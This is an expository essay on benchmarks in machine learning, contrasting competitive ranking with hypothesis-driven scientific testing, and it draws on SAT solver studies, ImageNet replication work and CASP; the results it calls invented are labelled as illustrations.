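# Benchmarks as Scientific Tests: Hypothesis-Driven Evaluation in Machine Learning

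## Two uses of a benchmark: ranking methods and testing explanations

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, used to compare methods for the same task. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to rank methods, and the one with the highest score is the best known, at least on that benchmark. But a benchmark can also test an explanation. A researcher who thinks they know why a method works can work out what scores to expect if the explanation is right, then check whether the results match. J. N. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, called the ranking experiments competitive testing and the explanatory ones scientific testing, and objected that a competition shows which algorithm is faster but not why.

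### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark tests how well methods recognise birds by their song. It holds 10,000 short recordings, each labelled with one of fifty species. The task is to name the species, and the metric (the scoring rule) is accuracy, the share of recordings that a method labels correctly. The recordings are divided into a fixed split, in which methods learn from 8,000 training recordings, researchers try out their choices on 1,000 validation recordings, and the published score comes from the remaining 1,000 test recordings. The split matters because a program can memorise its training recordings, so only its accuracy on other recordings shows whether it has learned anything about birds.

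Test scores become less reliable as the test data are reused. If a team tries a hundred variants on the test set and keeps the best, it has fitted its choice to those 1,000 recordings, and the winning score will overstate how well the method performs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as a form of training on the test data that often goes unnoticed until someone collects new samples. Competition organisers therefore keep a test set secret and publish only the scores.

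Those scores go on a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by their result on the benchmark. Researchers who call a method state of the art claim that it is the best known, usually because it has the highest average score. State-of-the-art performance is a key factor in peer review, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024). Leaderboards seldom show how uncertain a score is. The same paper cites a review of the leaderboard for MS MARCO, a benchmark built on web search questions, that found no significant difference between the top three models.

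A score means little without a baseline, an existing or simple method to compare the new one against. Langley (1988) gives two examples in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*. If 90% of the examples in a dataset belong to one class, a program that always guesses that class scores 90%, so a learner that scores 91% barely improves on it. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a score of 69% is close to the best possible.

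Most methods also have settings, such as training time, which researchers tune by trying several values and keeping whichever does best on the validation data. Comparisons most easily go wrong at this step. Drummond's *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006) borrowed the phrase "crippling the strawman" for the habit of tuning one's own method carefully while running the baseline on its default settings.

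Chance also affects benchmark scores. A neural network, the most common kind of learning program today, usually starts from random numbers and reads its training examples in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices in one run, so running several seeds shows how much results vary by chance. The scores of large neural networks can shift noticeably from seed to seed, so Langley's 1988 view that machine learning could mostly do without repeated runs is poor advice for them. He reasoned that the experimenter controls both the program and, with artificial data, its environment.

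An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method and leaves the rest unchanged. Langley called these "lesions", borrowing the term from neuroscientists, who cut out an area of the brain to learn what it does.

### "A beats B by two points"

Method B is an established neural network for birdsong. Method A is new and filters background noise out of a recording before its network processes it. A's network is also twice as large as B's and trains for twice as long. A's designers tune both methods with equal effort and run each with five seeds. A scores 84.7, 85.2, 86.3, 86.7 and 87.1, for an average of 86. B scores 82.9, 83.6, 83.8, 84.4 and 85.3, for an average of 84.

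This is the experiment that a ranking claim needs. A's worst run falls below B's best, so a single run of each could have put them in the wrong order. Over five seeds, though, A's lead is fairly clear, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.6 to 3.4 points. This interval reflects only variation between seeds. All ten runs used the same 1,000 test recordings, and the gap might differ on other recordings. The result supports a claim like "A ranks first on this benchmark, by about two points". *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) recommends such wording over "state-of-the-art" when gains are narrow or inconsistent, along with reporting how often and by how much the method wins.

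For some purposes, a ranking is enough. A park service that wants to count birds, and whose recordings resemble those in the benchmark, should install A. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) also recounts that Moritz Hardt credits this sort of competition with much of the field's progress.

A benchmark ranking depends on how the comparison is set up. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of methods for predicting patients' survival. Almost any method in it, including a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on which datasets, metric and way of averaging the analysts picked.

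It also leaves open why A won. The filter, the larger network and the longer training all changed together, so each is a confound for the other two, meaning a difference between the conditions, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, adds the training schedule, tuning effort and familiarity with the test set as possible causes of a small gain. The cause matters to anyone who wants to build on A. If the gain came from the network's size, B's owners need only enlarge B, but if it came from the filter, they should copy the filter, and so should people who work on whales.

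### "A's gain comes from its noise filter"

A's designers believe that the filter explains A's lead over B. Their belief becomes a hypothesis, a statement about how a method behaves or why, once it is specific enough that an experiment could show it to be false. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, suggest completing the sentence "If the hypothesis is right, then I should expect to observe..." The completion is the prediction, a measurable result that should appear if the hypothesis is true and should not appear if it is false. The designers' hypothesis leads to two predictions. Without the filter, A's score should drop to about 84, B's level. The filter should also contribute more as the recordings get noisier, from nothing in still air to a great deal in a gale.

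A recent template makes it hard to leave anything vague. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), researchers at Peking University and elsewhere have language models propose research ideas in six fields: the gap in knowledge, the hypothesis, the minimal test, the decisive metric, the result that would support the hypothesis and the result that would falsify it. For the birds, the gap is that nobody knows why A beats B. The minimal test is A with and without its filter at several levels of noise, and the decisive metric is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Support would be a difference that starts near zero and climbs with the noise; a flat line would falsify the claim. (The six fields serve, as it happens, to rank four language models against each other.)

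The original test set is unsuitable for this because its windy recordings may also have rarer birds or cheaper microphones, and the designers can't change one of these properties without the others. Langley made this point about natural data and recommended artificial data in which the experimenter controls one property. So the designers mix wind at chosen strengths into recordings from a quiet aviary, leaving the birds, microphones and labels unchanged. The table shows three possible results.

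| Wind added | Gap if the filter works by removing noise | Gap if the filter helps for some other reason | Gap if size or training time explains A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| light | 2 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| strong | 6 points | 2 points | 0 points |

*Invented results: accuracy of A minus accuracy of A without its filter.*

In the middle pattern, an ablation on the original benchmark would have shown a two-point drop, and the designers would have reported that the filter works. The filter does help, but their explanation of how it helps is wrong, and only varying the wind reveals this. The filter may merely even out the loudness, which a single line of code could do.

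The ablation also has a weakness. Removing the filter makes the program smaller, and the designers chose the remaining settings with the filter in place, so the reduced program may do badly for reasons unrelated to noise. A careful team would replace the filter with a component of equal size that cannot filter, then retune the program. It would also add a negative control, a change that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, asks for such controls to guard against experiments that researchers have unconsciously tuned to confirm a favoured explanation. The team could, for example, play all the recordings at half volume and check that the filter's contribution stays the same.

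Suppose the gap comes out at 0, 2 and 6, and the controls hold. The designers can then claim that the filter improves accuracy by coping with wind, and that it helps little on quiet recordings. This claim is narrower than "state of the art", but much more informative to someone with different recordings. It doesn't cover rain or traffic, which nobody tested. Qiu arranges claims on a ladder: numerical (A scores 86), comparative (A beats B), mechanistic (the filter is why), then claims about generalisation to new conditions and about progress on the real problem, in this case monitoring birds. A leaderboard can support at most the first two kinds of claim.

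### Hypotheses and significance tests

The word "hypothesis" has a different meaning in statistics, which causes confusion. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that two methods are equally good, and yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A standard t-test on the ten scores above gives a p-value of about 0.01. So if A and B were equally good, variation between seeds alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred such experiments. The test uses only the ten scores and no information about filters, so the p-value would be the same if A scored higher because of its size.

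Drummond (2008) uses the term "benchmark statistical testing" for the routine of training an algorithm and a competitor on a number of standard datasets, applying a null hypothesis test to one performance measure, and declaring a winner. His 2006 paper repeats the psychologist Jacob Cohen's list of ways people misread the result. They mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or that it is false, and they assume that rejecting the null hypothesis confirms the theory that led them to run the test. A low p-value also does not mean that a gain is large, because with enough data almost any difference becomes significant. Drummond therefore preferred confidence intervals, which show the size of the gain.

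A study can also test a scientific hypothesis without any p-value. If the designers had predicted 0, 2 and 6 and found 2, 2 and 2 on every seed, they would have to give up their explanation, and no test statistic would add much. Numbers that wobble are another matter. Forde and Paganini, who take experimental physics as their model, would write the result as

observed score = baseline score + μ × expected improvement,

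where μ measures how much of the predicted effect really occurred. In strong wind the expected improvement is six points, so μ near 1 vindicates the filter and μ near 0 sinks it. Everything else that moves the score, from the choice of dataset to the random starting point, blurs the estimate of μ. They thought it plausible that a good part of the published state-of-the-art claims could not tell μ from zero. Statistics here serves a question that somebody had already asked about the filter.

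"A beats B" is also a hypothesis in the statistical sense. *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research* (2024) counts claims that a new method outperforms an old one as legitimate hypotheses, provided that some possible result could prove them wrong. "A will beat B on next spring's recordings" meets that condition, but even if the prediction held, its success would not explain why A does better.

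### A recommendation since 1988

None of this advice is new.

- **1988.** Langley, in an editorial for the journal *Machine Learning*, called experiments worthwhile only insofar as they illuminate why learning methods succeed or fail.
- **1995.** Hooker urged researchers on algorithms to replace races with controlled experiments.
- **2006.** Drummond judged that the field had ignored most of Langley's advice and kept a narrow form of hypothesis testing.
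- **2018.** Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018), in *Winner's Curse?*, complained that empirical studies had become challenges to be "won", a line that Herrmann and colleagues quote.
- **2019.** Forde and Paganini asked researchers to state hypotheses before collecting data.
- **2024.** Herrmann and colleagues argued that most machine learning experiments are exploratory, a search for patterns, though researchers present them as confirmatory, a test of something fixed in advance. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, revived Hooker's term "scientific testing" for programs that learn by trial and reward.
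- **2026.** Diaz-Rodriguez proposed that papers put an idea and its predicted "signature" ahead of scores, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, opened its checklist with a falsifiable hypothesis.

Authors have repeated this advice for nearly forty years, presumably because they think few people follow it. Qiu does not blame the researchers. Shared code and standard datasets make a ranking easy to produce, reviewers reasonably ask for comparisons with known baselines, and a study that explains a failure may never report the best score. Still, some researchers do follow the advice. Jordan and colleagues surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading conference, and found that 91% of the empirical ones measured performance, while about 35% also contained experiments meant to show how an algorithm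 works.

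## Satisfiability solvers: which branching rule works, and why

Hooker took his example of scientific testing from logic. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Engineers translate questions about circuits, software and schedules into SAT and run programs called solvers on them. Hooker's example has four formulas over two variables, x1 and x2, each of which is either true or false:

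1. x1 or x2
2. x1 or not-x2
3. not-x1 or x2
4. not-x1 or not-x2

Formulas like these, which join variables or their negations with "or", are called clauses, and the variables and negated variables in them are called literals. Some of the best solvers of the early 1990s used a branching search, which repeatedly guesses a value for one variable and simplifies the clauses.

Suppose the search first sets x1 to true. Clauses 1 and 2 are now true, so the search deletes them. Not-x1 is false, so the search removes it from clauses 3 and 4, leaving "x2" and "not-x2". Clause 3 now forces x2 to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The search goes back and sets x1 to false. It then deletes clauses 3 and 4 and shortens clauses 1 and 2 to "x2" and "not-x2", which contradict each other again. No assignment therefore satisfies all four clauses.

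The steps of a search form a tree. The tree here has three nodes: the starting point and a dead end for each value of x1. On problems with a hundred variables, a tree can have millions of nodes. Its size depends heavily on the branching rule, which decides which variable to guess next and which value to try first. Hooker suspected that the rule was a key reason for these solvers' success. A 1992 competition and a later challenge by the research centre DIMACS could not test this, because they compared whole programs that differed in many other ways.

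### Two explanations of a good rule

*Branching Rules for Satisfiability* (Hooker and Vinay, 1995) starts from a successful rule by Jeroslow and Wang, which gives each literal L a score, J(L). Every clause that contains L adds 2⁻ⁿ to the score, where n is the number of literals in the clause, so a two-literal clause adds 1/4 and a three-literal clause adds 1/8. The search then sets the highest-scoring literal to true.

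Jeroslow and Wang had a reason for this. A clause with n literals is false for a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all possible assignments of true and false. Making L true removes every clause that contains L, and a high J(L) means that those clauses ruled out many assignments. The remaining subproblem should therefore be likelier to have a solution. Hooker and Vinay called this the satisfaction hypothesis and built a model of it. Adding up 2⁻ⁿ over all the clauses gives E, the number of clauses that a random assignment makes false on average. (In the example above, E is 4 × 1/4 = 1, and each of the four possible assignments does break exactly one clause.) The chance that a random assignment satisfies everything is at least 1 − E, so a low E is a good sign. Making L true removes the clauses with L, which subtracts J(L). It also shortens the clauses with not-L, which doubles their contribution and so adds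 J(not-L):

E after branching = E − J(L) + J(not-L).

The model led to several predictions. A "first-order" rule, which maximises J(L) − J(not-L), should beat Jeroslow–Wang, which ignores the J(not-L) term. A "reverse" rule, which maximises J(not-L) alone, should do worse than picking at random, because according to the model it picks the least promising branch. A "second-order" rule, which makes a more accurate estimate by allowing for clauses that share variables, should also beat Jeroslow–Wang.

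Hooker and Vinay ran nine branching rules on 152 problems from a DIMACS collection, sorted into 11 classes, and stopped any search that reached two hours. The table gives the averages for five of the rules on one class, which has 21 problems with 100 variables each.

| Rule | What it maximises | Nodes (thousands) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | 18,286 | 4,787 |
| Jeroslow–Wang | J(L) | 1,337 | 461 |
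| First-order | J(L) − J(not-L) | 17,302 | 4,378 |
| Reverse | J(not-L) | 1,227 | 414 |
| Two-sided | J(x) + J(not-x) | 507 | 183 |

*Searches that reached the two-hour limit count as two hours.*

The first-order rule did worse than Jeroslow–Wang in 9 of the 11 classes. That result alone did not refute the hypothesis, because when L has the highest score under this rule, not-L has the lowest, so a search that backtracks always enters the worst branch next. The reverse rule gave stronger evidence against the hypothesis, doing about as well as Jeroslow–Wang in 8 classes and better than random in 9. The second-order rule brought no general improvement either, and Hooker and Vinay gave up the satisfaction hypothesis.

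They then proposed the simplification hypothesis, that a good rule leaves the simplest subproblems, with fewer and shorter clauses. In a large search most nodes have no solution beneath them, so the search has to explore both branches anyway. The likelihood of a solution is then irrelevant, and the rule should make the two subtrees small. The model for this hypothesis is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. It follows one clause while the solver fixes randomly chosen literals. Each time a fixed literal affects the clause, there is an even chance that the clause becomes true and drops out or that it loses a literal. A clause with k literals therefore has probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ of shrinking to a single literal, which forces a value without any guessing. Over all clauses, the expected number of these forced values after making L true is

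a constant − 2J(L) + 2J(not-L).

This is the satisfaction criterion with the signs reversed, so the best literal under one model is the worst under the other. It also explains why Jeroslow–Wang and its reverse performed alike. Both choose the same variable and differ only in which value they try first, which hardly matters if the search must try both values. Since both branches matter, a rule should score a variable by J(x) + J(not-x). This two-sided rule beat Jeroslow–Wang in every class but one, and significantly in five.

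The case against the satisfaction hypothesis is stronger than the case for the simplification hypothesis. The simplification criterion, summed over both branches, gives the same total for every variable, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Hooker and Vinay obtained usable rules by dropping the negative term, much the same shortcut they had criticised in Jeroslow–Wang. They did not test the full criterion on single literals, where it would pick the same variable as the first-order rule, which did badly. Hooker called the study only a first step toward understanding good rules.

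### Plain code and node counts

Hooker and Vinay ran all nine rules inside the same rudimentary search program. They left out the devices that made other solvers fast, and their times were generally longer than those from the DIMACS challenge. Hooker conceded that the study made no contribution by conventional norms. But because the programs differed in little besides the rule, he could attribute the differences in performance to the rule.

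They also counted nodes, because both models concern the size of the tree, while running time also depends on the work done at each node. On one class of problems the second-order rule needed about 20 nodes where Jeroslow–Wang needed 1,600, yet it took 958 seconds against 16 because its calculations at each node were so slow. Running time alone would have made the rule look hopeless, although it had chosen its branches very well, so node counts were the fairer test of the satisfaction hypothesis. Even so, Jeroslow–Wang built about as many nodes or fewer in four of the five classes where the second-order rule always finished.

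Hooker's principle was to "measure what is predicted by the model, and nothing more". A rule that does more work at each node may produce a smaller tree. Instead of relying on total time to capture this trade-off, Hooker proposed modelling it too, then measuring what that model predicts, such as the number of literals deleted. These counts do not depend on the machine or the programmer's skill, so a slow prototype can produce them.

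### What is wrong with a race

In a race, by contrast, the programmer's skill matters a great deal. Hooker doubted that anyone could say how much a rival's program should be tuned to make the race fair, or what an untuned version of a new program would be. A new method may also have to compete with commercial code that contains decades of work. He cited the suggestion that interior-point methods, which solve large planning problems, might have seemed unpromising if they had appeared a few years later, after their established rival had improved.

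The benchmark problems are biased too, even when nobody cheats. Most enter the literature in a paper that introduces a new algorithm, and that paper would probably not have appeared if the algorithm had failed on them. This favors problems that existing methods can solve. Once researchers accept a set of problems, a method with different strengths looks poor on it, and its inventors are less likely to publish.

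Even a fair contest on representative problems would not show why the winner won. Hooker asked readers to imagine engineers who learned about bridges only by entering complete bridges in contests.

### A factorial design with two factors

His remedy was to generate problems for the experiment. In a factorial design, the researcher lists factors that might affect performance, such as problem size or clause density, and chooses a few levels of each. The researcher then generates a batch of problems for every combination of levels and compares average performance.

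If the Jeroslow–Wang rule works by finding solutions sooner, it should help little on problems that have no solution, whereas if it works by simplifying problems, it should help on both solvable and unsolvable ones. The DIMACS problems are a poor test of this because in six of the 11 classes the problems were either all solvable or all unsolvable, so a difference between the two kinds could come from their origins.

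The researcher generates random problems with 200 variables and 850 three-literal clauses, or 4.25 clauses per variable. *Heuristics Based on Unit Propagation for Satisfiability Problems* (Li and Anbulagan, 1997) reports that about half of random problems at that ratio have a solution. The researcher keeps 100 problems with a solution and 100 without, and runs both rules on all 200. The two factors are the branching rule and whether the problem has a solution.

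| Average nodes | Solution exists | No solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random branching | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Jeroslow–Wang | 1,000 | 2,500 |

*Invented results.*

Jeroslow–Wang cuts the search tree to an eighth of its size whether or not the problem has a solution, and problems without a solution need 2.5 times as many nodes under either rule. The two factors therefore do not interact, which favours the simplification hypothesis. If the bottom right cell (Jeroslow–Wang on problems without a solution) were 20,000 instead, the rule would help only on problems with a solution, as expected under the satisfaction hypothesis. Jeroslow–Wang would still have the better overall average, 10,500 nodes to 14,000, so a ranking would not distinguish the two explanations.

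The comparison has to use ratios because the unsolvable problems have larger trees. This size difference is the only reason the rule saves 7,000 nodes in one column and 17,500 in the other, which looks like an interaction. Taking logarithms before the analysis removes the apparent interaction.

Hooker and Vinay ran a factorial experiment with branching rule and problem class as factors, and 32 of the 80 interaction terms were significant. In one problem class, random branching took 0.6 seconds on average, while the Jeroslow–Wang rule took 2,001 seconds. The simplification model does not predict such a reversal.

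### Do results on generated problems carry over?

Hooker accepted that generated problems would be unrealistic, but he saw that random ones could also mislead. Practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty, even though nearly all random problems near the critical ratio are hard. Random generation almost never produces some of the structures that matter in practice, so the researcher has to guess what they are and build them in. Ouyang (1996), in *How good are branching rules in DPLL?*, showed how much structure can matter by constructing problems on which various sensible rules need on the order of 2^(n/5) steps for n variables, although a constant number would do.

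Li and Anbulagan provide the best evidence that such results can carry over. They wrote 12 solvers that differed only in which variables they examined by trial. A solver examined a variable by setting it to true and then to false, following the forced consequences each time and recording how much simpler the problem became. On random problems, a solver that examined every variable at every node built smaller trees and ran faster, despite the extra work, than one that estimated the effect with a formula close to the two-sided rule. The simplification hypothesis predicts this result. Examining more variables made the trees smaller, but the trials took time, and the fastest version, Satz, usually examined only the promising variables.

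Satz also outperformed other solvers. On random problems with 400 variables, it averaged 1,207 seconds, while three leading solvers averaged 3,592 to 4,544. After two small additions, it solved 13 of 16 structured problems from a well-known set within two hours, while the best of the others solved 8.

### Thirty years of solver competitions

Competitions continued after 1995 and have run regularly since 2002, and solvers have improved greatly. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) collected 24 historical solvers, mostly competition winners from 1992 to 2022, repaired the old code and ran everything on the same machines. Newer solvers fairly consistently solved more of the 2,000 problems, which came from six competition sets. The researchers saw a jump around 2006, when solvers began to simplify a problem before searching, and a less consistent one about a decade later.

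Developers test on past competition problems, so part of this gain may be adaptation to the benchmark. Biere and colleagues note this, and that they all compete in or organise the competition. The gains on the 2002 and 2011 sets make it unlikely that adaptation explains everything. Results on other tasks are mixed. In one comparison they cite, winners from 2016 to 2020 were mostly no better than MiniSat, a 2003 solver, at a related optimisation task. In another, the competition's runner-up came seventh on a different kind of problem. On a third task, a recent solver beat MiniSat by a wide margin. Hooker's worry about methods that fit the accepted problems was reasonable, but solvers still improved.

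Biere and colleagues also admit that their comparison gives no deeper understanding of why newer solvers are better, or whether all of their techniques are useful. A factorial design can at least separate broad causes. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared twenty-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers, and concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Biere and colleagues called the experiment "bogus", partly because the analysis overlooked wrong answers from some old solvers. They think correcting this would make the contribution of algorithms look even larger.

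The competition has since dealt with some of the old complaints. Entrants run on identical machines and, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, must supply a certificate for every answer in the main track. The 2026 SAT Competition also required each team to submit 20 new problems. But the team's own solver had to be able to finish at least ten of them within an hour, so the benchmark is still biased toward problems that existing methods can solve. KIT (2026) reports that the main-track winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each. Kissat had itself won in 2020, so the result does not show how much of the success is due to the newer part.

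### Taking the winners apart

Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011) used ablations to answer that kind of question in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, switching off MiniSat's features one at a time. They used 1,000 problems from 12 applications, including circuit testing and cryptanalysis. They shuffled each problem into ten versions, which gave 10,000 runs per configuration, and limited each run to 1,000 seconds.

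| Configuration | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| All features on | 9,068 |
| No restarts | 8,653 |
| Older method of tracking clauses | 8,409 |
| Older branching rule | 6,932 |
| No clause learning | 4,837 |

Clause learning, the most important solver feature, dates from 1996. When a solver reaches a dead end, it works out which guesses caused the conflict and adds a clause that forbids that combination. MiniSat's branching rule builds on this by favouring variables from recent conflicts. An older rule favours the literals that occur most often in the clauses still unsatisfied. It solved fewer runs than choosing variables at random, which solved 7,325, although it solved 477 that random branching did not. Katebi and colleagues could not explain why the older rule did worse, but they noted that it takes more time at every step. Because they counted runs solved within a time limit, their figures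 don't show whether the rule chose badly or was only slow. Counting nodes would have helped distinguish the two.

Ablation can also show that a winning solver is more complicated than it needs to be. Jamali and Mitchell (2019), in *Simplifying CDCL Clause Database Reduction*, replaced the 2018 champion's elaborate procedure for discarding learned clauses with a much simpler one, and the solver's performance stayed about the same.

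*Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks* (2018) is the study closest to Hooker's programme. It tests solvers of the MiniSat type, known as conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solvers, on nine families of generated formulas in many sizes. Every formula has a short proof that no solution exists, so a solver that takes a long time has searched badly. The experiments covered more than 650 solver configurations, only part of the full factorial design, and took hundreds of years of computing time. Some predictions from theory held up. For example, clause learning made a very large difference on formulas for which a plain branching search cannot produce a short proof.

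The study also tested a branching rule that the 2016 competition winner had introduced along with several other changes. The rule was sometimes better than the established one and sometimes worse, but usually the difference was not significant. It may still help on competition problems, since none of the generated formulas had a solution and some were too small for the theory behind them to apply.

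## ImageNet: what a competition can establish

Solver competitions produced faster solvers without explaining what made them faster. The best argument for accepting progress without explanation comes from image recognition, where a competition changed which methods nearly everyone uses.

ImageNet is a database of photographs from Flickr and image search engines, which its makers sorted under the nouns of WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. From 2010 to 2017 it was used in an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Each program then made five guesses at the class of every test image, and was marked correct if the label was among them. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label but carry only one, so allowing a single guess would have penalized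 some reasonable answers. But allowing five can be too lenient. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) points out that miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would earn full marks on a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher, argues in *Benchmarking Culture* (2026) that this contest is why the field uses neural networks today.

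### Any method, one test set

Moritz Hardt calls the principle behind such contests the iron rule of machine learning. "Anything goes on the training set," Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, so researchers can follow a theory, a hunch or a rival's code. Performance on the test set then determines whether the model is an advance.

The rule suited people who had heard too many promises about AI. In 1966, two leading AI researchers gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. DARPA, the US military research agency, funded much work of this kind but struggled to tell whether any of it was succeeding. In the late 1980s, it switched to shared problems with public training data and unseen test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace today's benchmarks to that decision.

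Under this rule, a paper doesn't have to explain why its method works. As Recht describes it, a successful paper shows that a method predicts well and perhaps adds a story about the brain or statistical physics, which doesn't seem to hurt. Hooker would call the lack of a required explanation a defect, but it also means that a wrong theory can't do much damage, because a method can win whether or not its explanation is right.

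In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt also agrees with critics about narrow research goals, gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians advise keeping test sets locked away. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," he writes. He argues that they worked anyway, and that somebody should find out why.

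### CASP and AlphaFold

Recht's other example comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory is slow. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) have asked teams to predict shapes that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The score is the percentage of certain carbon atoms, one per amino acid, that a prediction places within a threshold distance of their true positions, according to UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions*. In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, co-founder John Moult credits this common measure with exposing "duds" that the field would otherwise have pursued for years.

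DeepMind, a London AI company, won the 2018 contest with AlphaFold. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi judged in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the advance was roughly double the usual rate, though he added that academic groups had made one about as large between two earlier rounds, with little press coverage. A new version of AlphaFold dominated the 2020 contest, and by the next round the most successful entries all incorporated it, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. "Competitive testing on benchmarks can produce Nobel Prizes," Recht writes. The organisers recall in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that early rounds tested whether the methods were useful at all, and that the main question now is how close the field is to not needing experiments.

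### Did years of reuse spoil the test sets?

CASP poses new problems in every round, so nobody can tune a program to the answers. ImageNet had no such protection, because most papers reported accuracy on the same 50,000 validation images that most researchers had also used to develop their models. CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, has appeared in more than 15,000 papers.

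Reusing a test set can, in theory, greatly inflate scores. Avrim Blum and Hardt devised an attack that does this, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes its effect. The attacker submits 1,000 randomly filled answer sheets to a yes-or-no test with 10,000 questions, reverses every sheet that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote across all the sheets. The combined sheet scores about 60%, although the attacker has not read any of the questions. The inflation grows with √(i/N), where i is the number of submissions and N the number of questions.

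Researchers could therefore reasonably suspect that years of tuning had overfitted the models to the test sets, and that some of the apparent progress was an illusion. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) treated this suspicion as a hypothesis and worked out what it predicted. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so their scores should be the most inflated and should drop the most on new images. Each point gained on the old test set should therefore correspond to a gain of less than a point on a new one, and in the extreme case progress on the new one would level off.

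The researchers then rebuilt both test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 new images from the same parent collection, and two graduate students replaced the original student labellers. For ImageNet they again collected pictures from Flickr, using only those from a similar period, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers clicked on every picture in a grid of 48 that showed a given class. The final ImageNet set had 10,000 images, ten per class.

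All the models did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the ImageNet results, now counting only a model's first guess:

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

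With five guesses per image, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about what the 2013 and 2014 contest winners had scored on the original images.

Bad luck in drawing the new images can't explain a loss of this size. If a model has a true accuracy p, its measured accuracy on n random images varies with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 75% on 10,000 images that gives

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0043,

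or 0.43 points. About 95% of such measurements land within 0.85 points of the truth, and the models lost more than ten times that. The same figure explains the shuffling at the top of the table. PNASNet and NASNet-A were 0.4 points apart on the old images and are level to one decimal on the new ones, so which of them comes first is mostly chance, as it often is when the leaders of a ranking are close.

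Elsewhere the order hardly moved. Nor did the later models lose the most. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scores 70% on the old images should score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score about 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old images therefore corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 to a gain of about seventeen. The overfitting hypothesis predicted smaller gains on the new images, so in that form it failed. Recht and colleagues noted that their experiment could not rule out one other form, in which reuse of the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the line relating old and new scores would have been just as straight.

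### Where the missing points went

This left an 11-point drop without a cause. Recht and colleagues suspected the images, and in particular their selection frequency, the share of workers who click on an image as an example of its class. They had built three test sets from the same Flickr candidates, checking the labels of each by hand:

| Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
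|---|---|---|
| Ten that match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Ten with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the rule for picking images thus moved models' scores by 14 points. The first row shows the test set they treated as the faithful copy. Its images looked slightly easier than the originals, which averaged 0.71, yet models scored almost 12 points lower on them.

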